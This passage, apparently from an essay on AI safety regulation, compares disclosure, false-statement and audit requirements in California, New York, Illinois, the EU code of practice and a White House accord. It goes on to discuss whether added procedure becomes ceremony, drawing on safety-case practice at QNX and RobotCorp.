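Neither law stops a company from changing a threshold shortly before a release. The company must publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. It could apparently relax a threshold, release a model the next day, and meet the requirement with a post-hoc justification four weeks later.

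Every three months, large developers send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the state office to agree to one. Staff may therefore have used a powerful model for weeks before any official hears of the risk.

Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban can therefore apply to deliberate selection of evidence, but rarely to an honest misreading. In New York, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

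New York's legislators had considered a stricter law. An earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website listed steps that a developer had to take before deploying a model, with no option to take them at the time of deployment. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. The final law also lacks the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It does forbid large developers to operate in the state without first filing a disclosure statement, but it requires that statement to include names, addresses, owners and contact details, not test results.

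California also dropped an audit requirement. A State Assembly committee report describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law of this kind, and the first audits are due in 2028. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions transparency reports before deployment. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees a shift from describing how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

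This kind of audit can expose decoupling by showing that staff don't follow the written procedures. It comes too late to affect most releases. If a company releases a model every two months and the auditor visits once a year, a typical release is about six months old by the time of the visit. Expecting an audit may still make staff more careful, though accountability experiments suggest that it helps more when people don't know what the auditor wants to hear. In this case staff will roughly know, because the auditor mainly checks their work against the company's own framework.

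The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more detail about the decision itself. Signatories must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what conditions would undermine that reasoning, and how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' views played a part. A company can write all this after making the decision, but it has to commit to a specific account, which a leaked email or a former employee could later contradict.

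The White House accord is the least connected to any particular release. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

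### Whether more procedure means more ceremony

All these arrangements add paperwork, and an organisation that ignores its safety case can also ignore its list of challenges or its audit report. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a general version of this objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit. The Illinois law is open to this criticism because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without asking whether any of its models was safe to release.

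QNX's experience suggests that a more demanding procedure can reduce paperwork if it replaces a document that insiders never relied on. Before 2018 the company wrote every safety argument twice, once in the usual notation because outside auditors expected it, and once using probabilities to convince its own safety engineers. This was close to decoupling, although both versions were serious work. QNX then adopted eliminative argumentation, which produced a single case that served both groups. Hobbs reports that this significantly reduced the work.

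RobotCorp's team saved effort in a similar way. Once it found a serious defeater in one branch of the argument, it stopped developing that branch and looked for a different control, design or decision. A team that only needed a document would have finished the branch, because a gap looks bad. An auditor who judges safety cases by completeness would prefer the finished version, so such audits could discourage engineers from abandoning a failed argument.
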